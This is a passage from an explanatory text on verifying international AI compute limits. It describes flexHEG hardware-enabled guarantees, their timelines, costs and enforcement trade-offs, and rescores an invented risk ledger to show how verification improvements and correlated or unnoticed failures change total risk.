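The table's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which allows one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. The proposal, called flexHEG, puts a small open-source processor between an AI chip and everything else, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. Versions added to existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought one would take less than two years to design and test.

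The strongest reason to build such a device is that it could count computation the proof in the running example misses. Each processor would keep a list of how many operations every chip had contributed to its data. When one chip sent data to another, the list would be sent with the data, and the receiving processor would keep the highest count for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. For a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

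A prover might still disguise a partly trained model as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for such data or a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a prover that kept restarting from its last result would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. The proof design does not yet have a complete solution to this problem.

A flexHEG processor could also block forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would help when a state is powerful enough to ignore penalties. Changes to the rules could require signatures from several states, so that no single state controlled the rules.

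In return, both states would have to trust the same device in the prover's hands. Verification only requires that the prover can't open many enclosures without leaving a trace. Enforcement is harder because the device must disable the chip before an attacker gets control. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early ones may be less secure. The wider scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also involves overseeing production, tracking new chips and managing existing chips that lack the device.

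Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that an open design reduces dependence on a few vendors, but they expect international negotiations over the design to cause further delay. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that the development programme would cost $10–100 million, at most about as much as one large training run. States could reasonably fund it now to replace taps and guards later, and rely on those in the meantime.

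### Rescoring the running example

In the scored ledger, the hardware had a 10 percent chance of failure and the total was 18.0 percent. The next table shows how the total would change under several improvements. As before, the figures are invented and the groups are independent:

| Change | Group's chance of failure | New total |
|---|---|---|
| A tap replaces the card | Hardware: 10% to 3% | 11.6% |
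| Better monitoring and a clearer rule | Site and rule: 5% to 2.5% | 15.8% |
| A private seed and direct delivery of roots | Log and random challenge: 1% to 0.1% each | 16.5% |
| Better circuits and checker | Proof system: 2% to 1% | 17.1% |

Halving the proof system's risk removes only one percentage point from that group, while the tap removes seven from the hardware. The total falls by a little less than the points removed. The best improvement is therefore the one that removes the most points for the effort it takes, which is often in the largest group. An easy improvement to a small group can still be worthwhile.

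The 3 percent for the tap has to include the new risks that the tap itself introduces. If the tap also makes the site harder to protect, raising that group's figure from 5 to 8 percent, the total is 14.4 percent and almost half of the benefit is lost.

The calculation can also be wrong if both assumptions can fail for the same reason. Suppose 6 of the hardware's 10 points come from the chance of corruption in the office that approves the cards. If the same office approves the taps, those 6 points remain, and the total can't fall below 14.3 percent. The verifier would do better to divide the office's powers, especially if it also approves the audit program.

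The method is least reliable when nobody would notice a failure. A low figure may then mean only that nobody has looked, so the largest number in the ledger may not mark the largest risk. The risk from unnoticed failures also grows over time. If an assumption has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and someone promptly notices and repairs every failure, the risk stays near 1 percent. If nobody notices, the chance that it has already failed reaches 9.6 percent after ten years. It can therefore be worth replacing such an assumption with one that is just as likely to fail but whose failure the verifier would notice.
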